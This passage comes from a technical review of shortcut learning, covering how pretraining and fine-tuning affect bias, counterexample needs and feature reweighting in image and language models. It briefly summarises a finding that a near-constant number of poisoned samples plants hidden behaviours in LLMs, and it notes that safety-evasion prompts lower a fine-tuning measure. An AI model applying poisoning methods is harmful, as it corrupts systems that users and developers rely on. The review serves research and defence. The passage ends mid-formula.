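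One group contained yellow landbirds. Adding a small yellow patch to a photograph raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 percentage points in the networks trained from scratch, but lowered it by 4 points in the pretrained ones. Another group had human faces in the background. Adding a face raised confidence in "landbird" by up to 4 points in the pretrained networks and had no significant effect on those trained from scratch.

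ImageNet pretraining had therefore suppressed the yellow shortcut and introduced a weaker one based on faces. Since the networks learned the "landbird" label only from Waterbirds, pretraining probably made faces easier to detect and fine-tuning then linked them to the label. Shah and colleagues did not vary the amount of fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the face shortcut would fade with more data.

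### How much pretraining data it takes

Benefits of pretraining can also last through fine-tuning. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks to identify animals in 129,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, then measured the networks' effective robustness on photographs from other cameras.

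The amount of pretraining data affected robustness most. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a sixth of the reported size of the fine-tuning set, noticeably improved robustness, but 5,000 images gave about the same result as no pretraining. The content of the images mattered little. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects were as robust as those pretrained only on its animals, even though the task was to recognise animals. When the total number of images was fixed, the number of classes they came from made no difference, though computer-generated fractals helped less than photographs.

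Effective robustness showed no particular trend over 12 passes through the fine-tuning data, whereas in the earlier experiments by Andreassen and colleagues it peaked and then declined. The wildlife test images come from unfamiliar cameras, so fine-tuning may leave many of the features that matter there unchanged. But Ramanujan and colleagues found that pretraining gave no such advantage on some other datasets, including one of satellite images, and they could not identify what made the wildlife data different.

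### Inherited biases in language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify occupations from a dataset of more than 400,000 online biographies. They removed the pronouns from the biographies, but the classifier still recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often when the original text used "he" as when it used "she".

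Models trained from random weights had almost the same biases as those fine-tuned from the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93 across 28 occupations. This suggests that most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data, as one would expect from Wang and Russakovsky's results on large datasets.

However, balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation hardly changed the pretrained model's bias. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing doesn't change the other words in the biographies. Changes to the fine-tuning data sometimes reduced bias in models without pretraining, so pretraining may have made the bias harder to correct.

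More recent work finds inherited preferences that survive much more fine-tuning than the 4,096 images in the eyebags experiment. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which developers use to score possible answers when training other models. They fine-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models, on the same human preferences. They then had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

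The Llama models ranked words about individual success and freedom higher than the Gemma models did, and words about love and relationships lower. This gap narrowed as the training data grew from 13,000 preference pairs to 106,000, and the researchers estimate that closing most of it takes about 100,000. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

More passes over the same data did not substitute for more data. In a run with two passes over 77,000 pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, before the first pass ended. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap in two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

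Other tests show a lasting effect of pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two language models on each other's instruction data, with about 350,000 examples in each set. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The models' biases resembled those of models with the same pretraining more than those of models with the same fine-tuning data. The groups overlapped heavily, however. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, they scored 0.104 when grouped by pretraining and 0.028 when grouped by fine-tuning data. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found that the largest shifts in values came early in training and that the choice of original model had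 a persistent effect.

These biases may persist because few of the examples are relevant to them. For instance, two answers to a programming question provide little information about the relative worth of love and freedom. None of the three studies counted the relevant examples.

### Reconciling the two directions

More fine-tuning examples made RoBERTa rely more on word overlap but made CelebA networks depend less on their gender pretraining. Both results could occur because a model fine-tuned on more data relies more on the features that predict the labels in that dataset. This helps if the data are more reliable than the pretrained prior and does harm if they are less reliable.

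| Pretrained prior | Fine-tuning data | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reliance on the shortcut | Mostly support it | Reliance grows with more data | Word overlap in MNLI |
| Strong reliance | Support the target feature more | Effect of pretraining fades | Gender and earrings |
| Strong reliance | Strongly support the shortcut | Effect of pretraining grows | Gender and objects in COCO |
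| Strong reliance | Do not contain the shortcut | Reliance remains | Chain pattern and CIFAR-10 |

The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that change the fine-tuning data but keep the same pretrained model. In the eyebags experiment, a different mix of 1,024 images greatly reduced the bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found an even larger contrast for hair colour in CelebA, where gender is a shortcut. They edited photographs of women so that each woman appeared once with blond hair and once without. A pretrained network fine-tuned on only 64 of these images was more robust than the same network fine-tuned on all of CelebA, even though the small set contained no men.

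Balancing the fine-tuning data does not always remove inherited biases. It did not remove the link between age and gender in Salman and colleagues' experiment with faces, and balancing the biographies did little to reduce bias in RoBERTa. Which feature a model adopts depends on how easily it can extract each one, as well as on the labels.

The account is also about the number of examples, not the number of passes over them, so it does not by itself explain why extra passes over MNLI made BERT rely less on word overlap.

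The account is well supported for image networks when the fine-tuning data contain the shortcut and vary it independently of the answer. For language models, it is still a plausible hypothesis. A direct test would take two versions of one model, one with a sound prior and the other with a biased one, and fine-tune each separately on increasing amounts of sound data and of biased data. None of these studies tested all four combinations of prior and data.

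## How many counterexamples does it take to change the feature a model uses?

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends heavily on its pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this with the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), a collection of tasks in which a model can rely on either a rule of grammar or a superficial cue. They fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa, pretrained on 1 million to about 30 billion words.

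### The MSGS experiments

MSGS pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, which gives 20 classification tasks. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not "Cats who are eating mice purr". Surface features, such as whether a sentence contains "the", how long it is, and whether it capitalises its words like a title, require no grammar. A task's two features always agree in the basic training set but disagree in the test sentences. The test sentences also come from different templates, so a model cannot succeed just by recognising the training templates.

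The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers on the test sentences and the answers that the linguistic rule gives:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers that agree with the linguistic rule, and FP and FN are the numbers that disagree. The surface rule gives the opposite answer on every test sentence, so scores range from 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule to −1 for one that always follows the surface rule. If the two classes are the same size and a model follows the linguistic rule on a fraction p of each, the formula reduces to 2p − 1, so a model that follows it 75% of the time scores 0.5.

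Warstadt and colleagues pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text and also tested the public RoBERTa-base. In separate runs, they replaced 0, 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples (0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1%).

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples at which grammar overtakes the surface cue |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
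| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Partly switched at 0 |

These thresholds combine all 20 tasks, which differed greatly. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. In the task that pairs capitalisation with irregular past-tense verbs, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples to reliably learn the grammatical rule, while RoBERTa-base needed 10. When the surface cue was the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed grammar without any counterexamples, even though "the" predicted every training label.

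Near a threshold, the rule a model learns can depend on chance. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports a similarly sharp switch in models that learn to turn statements into questions, as the mix of sentence types changes in a training set of fixed size. Training was unstable more often when the set mixed sentences that favour different rules, and less often when one type dominated.

### Why more pretraining lowers the number

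More pretraining could help by teaching a model either to detect grammatical features or to prefer them. To separate these effects, Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on each feature without a competing cue. Most models learned nearly all the features, including many models that later preferred the surface cue. The main exceptions were two grammatical features that models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned poorly. The researchers excluded failed combinations of model and feature from their results. They concluded that models learn to represent grammatical features early in pretraining but need far more text to learn to prefer them.

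For an ideal learner, more pretraining weakens the prior against the grammatical rule, so fewer counterexamples can overturn it. If every counterexample adds the same amount of evidence, a model that needs 10 counterexamples started with about a tenth of the bias, in log-odds, of a model that needs 100. Real networks don't update this regularly, but those with more pretraining do need fewer counterexamples, as this account predicts.

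However, the experiment does not rule out a role for extractability. The single-feature tests show that a model can learn a feature from a large, clear training set, but not how quickly it does so. More pretraining may also have made grammar easier to extract, and in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, models needed a lower rate of counterexamples when the feature was easier to extract. Unlike the other models, RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web pages, so its advantage may not come from the quantity of text alone.

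### Adding counterexamples to MNLI

Counterexamples also work in a large dataset written by people. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, using the same 30 sentence patterns as HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT might have memorised the 30 patterns, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some of them left out of the training data. BERT still did well on the missing patterns that begin with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0% on passives where the premise implies the hypothesis, as "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". The training data still included many passives with the opposite label, so the counterexamples may have replaced BERT's old shortcut with a new one,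 that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis.

The benefit also carried over to a separate dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Accuracy improved greatly on short sentences but only modestly on long ones, possibly because most HANS sentences are short.

McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples BERT needs to change the feature it uses. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried 101, 405 and 1,215. They made each counterexample by swapping the subject and object of a sentence from MNLI and labelling the new sentence as not implied by the original. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not imply "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".

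This also tested McCoy and colleagues' explanation that BERT has the relevant grammar but does not use it. If they are right, a few swapped pairs should be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If BERT instead lacks the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction.

| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
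| Overlap misleads: all | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Subsequence misleads | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Constituent misleads | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Overlap gives the right answer | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI, BERT classified every swapped pair correctly. It also improved on relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which the added pairs did not target. This supports the idea that BERT already represented the grammar but wasn't using it. Passives remained difficult, so BERT may represent their grammar poorly. Tripling the added pairs to 1,215 made little difference overall.

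Some of the improvement came from the model answering "implied" less often in general, since accuracy fell by 19 points on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer. Average accuracy across both kinds of overlap pair rose from 62% to 75%, a much smaller gain than on the misleading pairs alone.

The kind of counterexample mattered as well as the number. In another version, Min and colleagues kept the original MNLI premise and swapped only the hypothesis. With 405 of these pairs, accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs was 40% instead of 71%. With 101, it was 7%, lower than with no added pairs. The original premise often uses different words from the hypothesis, so these pairs probably contradict the overlap rule less directly. Scrambling the words of both sentences did not help. Even on passives, accuracy was 13% with the largest set of swapped pairs and 1% with the largest set of passive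 pairs.

### The counterexamples already in the data

MNLI already contains some counterexamples, and pretrained models learn from them. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* by removing the pairs with the most word overlap among those not labelled "implied". After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS, like a BERT model without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

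By their count, MNLI has 727 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not imply it. They removed about 25,000 pairs (6.4%), so the models probably also learned from pairs with partial overlap.

The study also helps explain why extra passes over MNLI make BERT rely less on overlap. BERT's ordinary accuracy levelled off after about three passes, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Its training loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 passes to get close to zero, far longer than its average loss did. BERT therefore learned the common cases first and kept learning from the rare counterexamples long afterwards.

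Models need many more counterexamples to drop some shortcuts than others. Quora Question Pairs contains 247 pairs of questions that use the same words but have different meanings. Pretrained models fine-tuned on the dataset scored only 36% to 43% on PAWS, about the same as a BERT model without pretraining (41%). Tu and colleagues then trained models directly on examples from two challenge sets, HANS and PAWS. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on PAWS, even with all 11,990 PAWS training examples. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than HANS sentences, averaging 21 words rather than 9.

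### Extrapolation and bias

Pretraining helps models generalise from a few counterexamples, but biased data can still mislead them. In line with their theorem, Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs, but does not help when the fine-tuning data include every kind of input in misleading proportions.

Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A test set that reverses these proportions contains only kinds of photographs the model has seen, so the fine-tuning data determine how the model classifies them. Photographs taken at night would be new, and the pretrained features could affect how the model classifies those.

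Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested 55 pretrained networks on three newer test sets for ImageNet. They trained a classifier to identify which test images looked like ordinary ImageNet photographs. On the sets of sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining improved effective robustness much more for images that didn't look like ImageNet photographs than for those that did, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. On the third set, which closely resembles ImageNet, no network's effective robustness exceeded 1.8 points.

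MSGS seems to contradict this, because RoBERTa-base resisted a cue that predicted every label in its fine-tuning data. But without counterexamples, the two features always agree in those data, so every test sentence combines them in a new way. The model has to extrapolate, and pretraining can affect which rule it follows. As counterexamples accumulate, the fine-tuning data increasingly determine the rule.

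The tinted photographs show the same pattern. Pretraining provided almost no extra robustness when half of the training photographs had a tint that matched their class and the rest had random tints, but it provided some when 90% had matching tints. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that such rare exceptions are almost like new inputs, and that pretrained networks extrapolate better from them. They explain Tu and colleagues' results the same way.

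### Sixty-four photographs

If pretraining already enables a model to extrapolate, the fine-tuning dataset can be small and narrow as long as it is unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied this idea to CelebA, in which 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. Their fine-tuning dataset had 64 images, made up of 32 photographs of women and an edited version of each. The image-editing model also tended to change skin tone and eye colour, so the researchers kept only its changes to the hair. Features such as age and hairstyle therefore did not predict the label.

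They fine-tuned CLIP on these images and, for comparison, on the whole CelebA training set of about 160,000 photographs. After training on all of CelebA, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was hardly better than that of networks trained from scratch with the same average accuracy. After training on the 64 images, its average accuracy was high and its worst-group accuracy was much better than those networks' results would predict. Networks trained from scratch on edited images were also robust, but they were substantially less accurate, even with many more images. CLIP also generalised better from women to men than these networks did.

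CLIP also did well after training on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, although the edited images worked better.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing bias. CLIP could already classify hair colour before fine-tuning by matching photographs to the words "blond" and "non-blond". Training on the 64 images took 16 passes with all the images in one batch, so it updated the weights only 16 times, compared with thousands of times for training on all of CelebA. Some of the robustness may therefore come from leaving a good classifier nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 ordinary CelebA photographs, with their usual bias, would help separate this effect from that of removing bias.

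*Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses a better control to test whether 50 counterexamples can correct a network that has already learned a shortcut. The network had learned to associate a small patch with cars in CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding the patch to photographs of other things changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the shortcut. After an update on 50 counterexamples, the patch changed only about 10% of predictions, and accuracy on cars rose from 48% to 81%. After a control update on matched examples without the patch, the patch still changed about 25% of predictions. The counterexamples did better than the control in all five repetitions.

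### Share or absolute number?

Most of these experiments cannot show whether a model responds to the number of counterexamples or to their share of the data, because the two rise together. In MSGS, 1% of the training set is always 100 sentences, and Min and colleagues always added their pairs to the same MNLI training set.

The share of counterexamples also depends on which pairs one counts. The 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule are less than 0.1% of the dataset, but 11% of the pairs that provide direct evidence about the rule. The second figure may matter more, because a model can learn a shortcut from a tiny part of a dataset. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) added actors' names to film reviews so that each name went with one sentiment. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong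 sentiment. Names in 0.1% of reviews had a significant effect, even when some of them occasionally appeared with the opposite sentiment.

Researchers can separate the effect of the counterexamples' share of the training data from the effect of their number by keeping every counterexample and discarding some of the ambiguous examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) discarded examples until all groups were the same size. Larger networks then had lower worst-group error. When the study instead kept all the data and gave the smaller groups more weight, larger networks had higher worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced dataset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with extra weight on the smaller groups. The two networks had almost the same average error.

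The study's explanation is that large networks tend to adopt the rule that leaves them less to memorise. As an invented example, suppose a dataset has 10,000 ambiguous examples and 100 counterexamples, and the target feature gives the wrong answer on 5% of both because of labelling errors or unclear cases. A network that relies on the shortcut has to memorise roughly the 100 counterexamples, while one that relies on the target feature has to memorise about 505 exceptions. Discarding 9,000 ambiguous examples reduces those exceptions to about 55, so relying on the target feature now requires less memorising, even though the number of counterexamples has not changed. If the target feature were always right, relying on it would require no memorising, however many ambiguous examples there were.

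*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for simple classifiers. Discarding data from the larger group helps when the data have tails, as in a bell curve, but makes no difference when they have hard limits, as in a uniform distribution. A larger sample from a bell curve contains more extreme values. The highest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9. A classifier that has to fit every example therefore moves its boundary towards the smaller group.

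*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of malicious examples needed to plant a hidden behaviour stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows, including in fine-tuning. The number of counterexamples needed to overcome a shortcut may not stay constant, because every ambiguous example in the dataset reinforces the shortcut.

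None of these experiments varies the two quantities independently for a shortcut in a pretrained language model. The results for image classifiers suggest that developers who cannot find more counterexamples may still be able to weaken a shortcut by discarding ambiguous examples. But they need to know which examples are ambiguous, because discarding counterexamples too can do harm, as it did in LaBonte and colleagues' test on Waterbirds.

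## Does fine-tuning build new features or reweight old ones?

The 405 sentence pairs that corrected BERT's errors on swapped subjects and objects probably worked by reweighting, which means changing how much an existing feature affects the answer. Fine-tuning could also build features that the pretrained model lacked, or destroy ones that it had. (In the earlier theory, lazy learning only reweights features, while rich learning also changes them.)

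### How to tell the difference

A model that has lost a feature can give the same answers as one that still has the feature but doesn't use it. To tell which is the case, researchers have to examine the model's internals or train it further.

| Test | What researchers do | Result that suggests reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a probe for the old feature on the fine-tuned model | The probe is still accurate |
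| Pruning | Set a few of the fine-tuned model's weights to zero | The old behaviour returns |
| Last-layer retraining | Freeze the other layers and train a new output layer on balanced data | The model stops relying on the shortcut |
| Fine-tuning back | Train the fine-tuned model on the original task again | It relearns faster than a model that never had the ability |

Each test can mislead. A probe can find information that the model no longer uses. Researchers choose which weights to prune based on those weights' effect on the old task, so some improvement on that task is unsurprising. A model may relearn quickly because it kept related skills. To find out whether fine-tuning built a useful feature, researchers need to test the model before and after fine-tuning.

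### A counting task with a shortcut

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) combined several of these tests in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They pretrained a transformer with about 3 million weights on five kinds of task, including counting how often a given letter appears in part of a string. A code at the start of each input specified which letter to count. They then fine-tuned the model to count only the letter b.

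In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, b appeared exactly once more than a, so the model could use a shortcut: count the a's and add one. The researchers also varied how often b was the letter to be counted in the pretraining counting examples. The table shows the model's accuracy at counting b in strings where the shortcut didn't work.

| Share of b in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | Shortcut in 80% of strings, 1,000 steps | Same, 10,000 steps | Shortcut in all strings, 1,000 steps | Same, 10,000 steps |
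|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1% | 6.1% | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 58.3% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 90.1% | 19.6% |

When a fifth of the strings broke the pattern, the model that had rarely counted b learned the shortcut first and the correct rule later. This resembles BERT's slow improvement on HANS during extra passes over MNLI. The models that had often counted b counted it correctly throughout.

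When every fine-tuning string fitted the pattern, longer training led even models that had counted b almost perfectly to rely on the number of a's instead. This shift was slower if counting b had been common in pretraining. An ideal learner would have kept its original preference, because both rules fit these data. The models may have shifted because they still made mistakes on strings altered to contain the pattern, and the shortcut helped reduce their errors. After 1,000 steps, models fine-tuned only on strings without the pattern correctly answered between 83% and 96% of the patterned strings if counting b had been common in pretraining.

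The size of each weight update mattered too. A learning rate ten times lower preserved the sound ability of the model in the last row, which still scored 73.9% after 10,000 steps on data where the shortcut always worked. But it also prevented the model in the first row from learning such an ability. That model reached only 8.9% after training on data where the shortcut worked 80% of the time.

### The wrapper account

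Jain and colleagues argue that fine-tuning usually leaves the old ability in place and adds a "wrapper", a small transformation of its output. In this task, the old ability is counting a's, and the wrapper adds one to the count.

To find the wrapper, the researchers looked for the neurons whose removal should most improve the count of a's. In models that had rarely counted b's before learning the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons improved their counting of a's and worsened their counting of b's. The researchers also wrote a counting program into another transformer's weights and fine-tuned it on the shortcut. Removing a single weight then raised its accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so it was not just repeating one common number.

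Linear probes could still read the number of a's from most of the fine-tuned models. The main exception was models that had rarely counted b in pretraining and were fine-tuned at the higher learning rate. In another version of the experiment, pretraining included two extra codes used only for counting a's. After fine-tuning, the usual code no longer produced the right count, but the extra codes did if b had been common in pretraining, so the old ability was available without further changes to the weights.

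Fine-tuning the models to count a's again gave more mixed results. Models that had often counted b's relearned the task in 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000, compared with 4,500 for a model that had only learned to count b's. This reduction is modest, and these are the models in which pruning gave the clearest evidence of a wrapper. However, the comparison model also needed a higher learning rate.

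The wrapper account depends on small weight changes. When the researchers fine-tuned the programmed transformer at a high learning rate, it learned to count b's correctly unless the shortcut always gave the right answer. However, they could not recover its original program by fine-tuning it back. They limit their claim to the common practice of fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining, often 10 to 1,000 times lower.

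Another experiment used language models with 91 million parameters that write children's stories. Pretraining taught these models to include a plot twist on request, and fine-tuning was meant to remove that ability. Two models fine-tuned on stories without twists, at different learning rates, still wrote twists in 44% and 69% of stories. A stronger method, which also added requests for twists to stories that had none, cut the rate to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen a twist.

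The researchers then trained all these models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the two models fine-tuned with the stronger method wrote twists 44% and 56% of the time, compared with 31% for the model that had never seen one. After 300 steps, they wrote twists 81% and 69% of the time, compared with 44%. The twists were identified by a classifier with 92% accuracy, so small differences mean little, but those two models clearly had a head start.

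### Retraining only the last layer

Image networks that rely on a shortcut often represent the target feature well too. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained networks normally, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. For comparison, they did the same with networks trained by group DRO, a method that adjusts the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

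| Dataset | Ordinary training | With last layer retrained | Group DRO | With last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA hair colour | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Toxic comments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| MNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

Changing only the last layer made ordinary networks about as robust as those trained specifically for robustness. Group DRO therefore seems to help mainly by weighting existing features better in that layer.

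The same test helps explain why long training can reduce robustness. On CelebA, networks that saw both hair colours equally often had a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% if training stopped at the best point and 46.1% if it continued to the end. Retraining the last layer raised these figures to 89.6% and 88.3%. The extra training made the networks rely more on gender but hardly damaged the features for recognising hair colour. More generally, five passes over the data were enough to get close to the best result after last-layer retraining, and further passes rarely changed that result.

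These networks could have learned the useful features during pretraining or fine-tuning. To find out which, Izmailov and colleagues also trained a new last layer on networks that had never been fine-tuned on the dataset. On Waterbirds, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% this way, compared with 92.9% when the whole network was fine-tuned first. A larger network, pretrained on ImageNet-22k, reached 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. ImageNet-22k has classes for many of the birds in Waterbirds, so this dataset is a poor test of whether fine-tuning can build features.

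Fine-tuning helped more on CelebA, where it improved the result for every network tested. The best result was 88.3% without fine-tuning and 92.2% with it, but these came from different networks, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit exactly. In many of the networks, gender became harder to read from the features during fine-tuning, even though it was a useful shortcut in the training data.

### Which layers hold the shortcut

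Last-layer retraining can show that a network still has useful features, but not whether the shortcut changed the earlier layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) tested for such changes by training different parts of a network on different data. At each step, one copy of the network received photographs in which the shortcut was useless, and another received the same photographs with the shortcut added. The copies shared some layers, which learned from only one version of the data, while each copy's other layers learned separately.

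The table shows results for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on a version of Waterbirds, tested on birds with random backgrounds. "Matching" means the researchers matched the background to the bird in 127 of every 128 training photographs. The middle two figures are calculated from the shares of the extra error the researchers report for each part of the network.

| Backgrounds seen by earlier layers | Backgrounds seen by last layer | Error |
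|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 2.1% |
| Random | Matching | About 2% |
| Matching | Random | About 7% |
| Matching | Matching | 18.2% |

Training the last layer on random backgrounds removed about two-thirds of the extra error, which agrees with the results of last-layer retraining. Across three datasets and four network designs, it removed between 67% and 88%. The remaining error came from earlier layers that represented the birds less well.

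In the second row, a last layer trained on matching backgrounds hardly used them if the earlier layers had learned from random ones, so learning the shortcut also involved the earlier layers. This casts some doubt on the idea that fine-tuning only reweights features, but it does not prove that fine-tuning built a new background feature. The pretrained network may already have had one that training on random backgrounds suppressed. Comparing both fine-tuned versions with the pretrained network would help settle this.

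No single part of the network accounted for the whole shortcut, and where the shortcut appeared depended on the feature. When the shortcut was a digit stamped in the corner of each photograph, a vision transformer encoded it mostly in its early layers. Gender in CelebA appeared mainly in the layers just before the last one. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods that freeze or retrain particular layers need to suit the dataset and the network.

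### Fine-tuning's share of a single response

The effect of fine-tuning a large language model can also vary from prompt to prompt. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures this effect by comparing the fine-tuned model with its pretrained version. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. At each layer, the researchers feed the fine-tuned model's current numbers into both versions of the layer. The pretrained layer's output is the pretraining component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component.

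If P is the sum of the pretraining components over all layers and F is the sum of the fine-tuning components, both at the prompt's last token, then

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of the numbers. If P has a size of 90 and F a size of 10, the score is 10%.

Nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters mostly had higher scores on chat conversations, which resemble fine-tuning data, than on ordinary web text. In eight of the nine, the score separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of at least 0.89. Prompts designed to get around safety training tended to lower the score.

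The fine-tuning component also affects behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues made it 25% larger at every layer of Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. Choosing the best scale for each subject in a broad knowledge test significantly improved accuracy in 71% of subjects, by 1 to 3 points on average. Part of fine-tuning's effect can therefore be strengthened or weakened after training.

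This fits reweighting, but a newly built feature could respond to the adjustment in the same way. TuCo measures how much fine-tuning changes a model's computation, but does not distinguish new features from reweighted ones. It also detects changes that have little effect on the answer. In Llama 2 7B, adding examples of refusals to a prompt raised the score even after the model had begun to refuse.

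### Where features do change

In these experiments, the strongest sign that fine-tuning changes features comes from language models. Izmailov and colleagues trained a new last layer on models before and after fine-tuning on MNLI, where negation words such as "never" are the shortcut, and also tested how well a last layer could detect those words. All the figures are worst-group accuracies.

| What the new last layer predicts | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
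|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, before fine-tuning | 37.4% | 34.4% | 58.5% | 61.8% |
| Correct answer, after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Negation, before fine-tuning | 69.9% | 57.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% |
| Negation, after fine-tuning | 83.6% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |

Guessing among the three answers would give about 33% accuracy, so BERT's pretrained features were almost useless to a new last layer. Fine-tuning made both the correct answer and the shortcut easier to extract. Some of this gain may come from moving information to the one position in the text where BERT's last layer reads activations. The pretrained model's quick response to swapped sentences suggests that it could have had the necessary grammar elsewhere, but fine-tuning still had to combine it into a feature that the last layer could use.

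More recent studies have looked directly for new features in chat models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training by learning one dictionary of features for both models. The standard method wrongly labelled many features as unique to the chat model. A corrected method still found some chat-specific features that affected the model's behaviour, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

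Fine-tuning can also disturb features unrelated to the task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks changes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. The autoencoder was trained before fine-tuning, so its features stay fixed and any difference comes from the model. The overall arrangement of the activations looked well preserved, but some features switched on or off. Features for code changed even when the fine-tuning task involved no programming.

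### What reweighting means for the amount of data

If fine-tuning mostly reweights features, a small dataset can change behaviour a great deal. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) contrasts fast suppression of behaviour with slow drift in a model's representations. It includes a simple model of fine-tuning in which the features stay fixed, each at right angles to the others, and only the output layer learns. In such a model, one training step on the whole dataset changes the scores that a feature gives to the possible answers by

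η × L² × q × (t − p)

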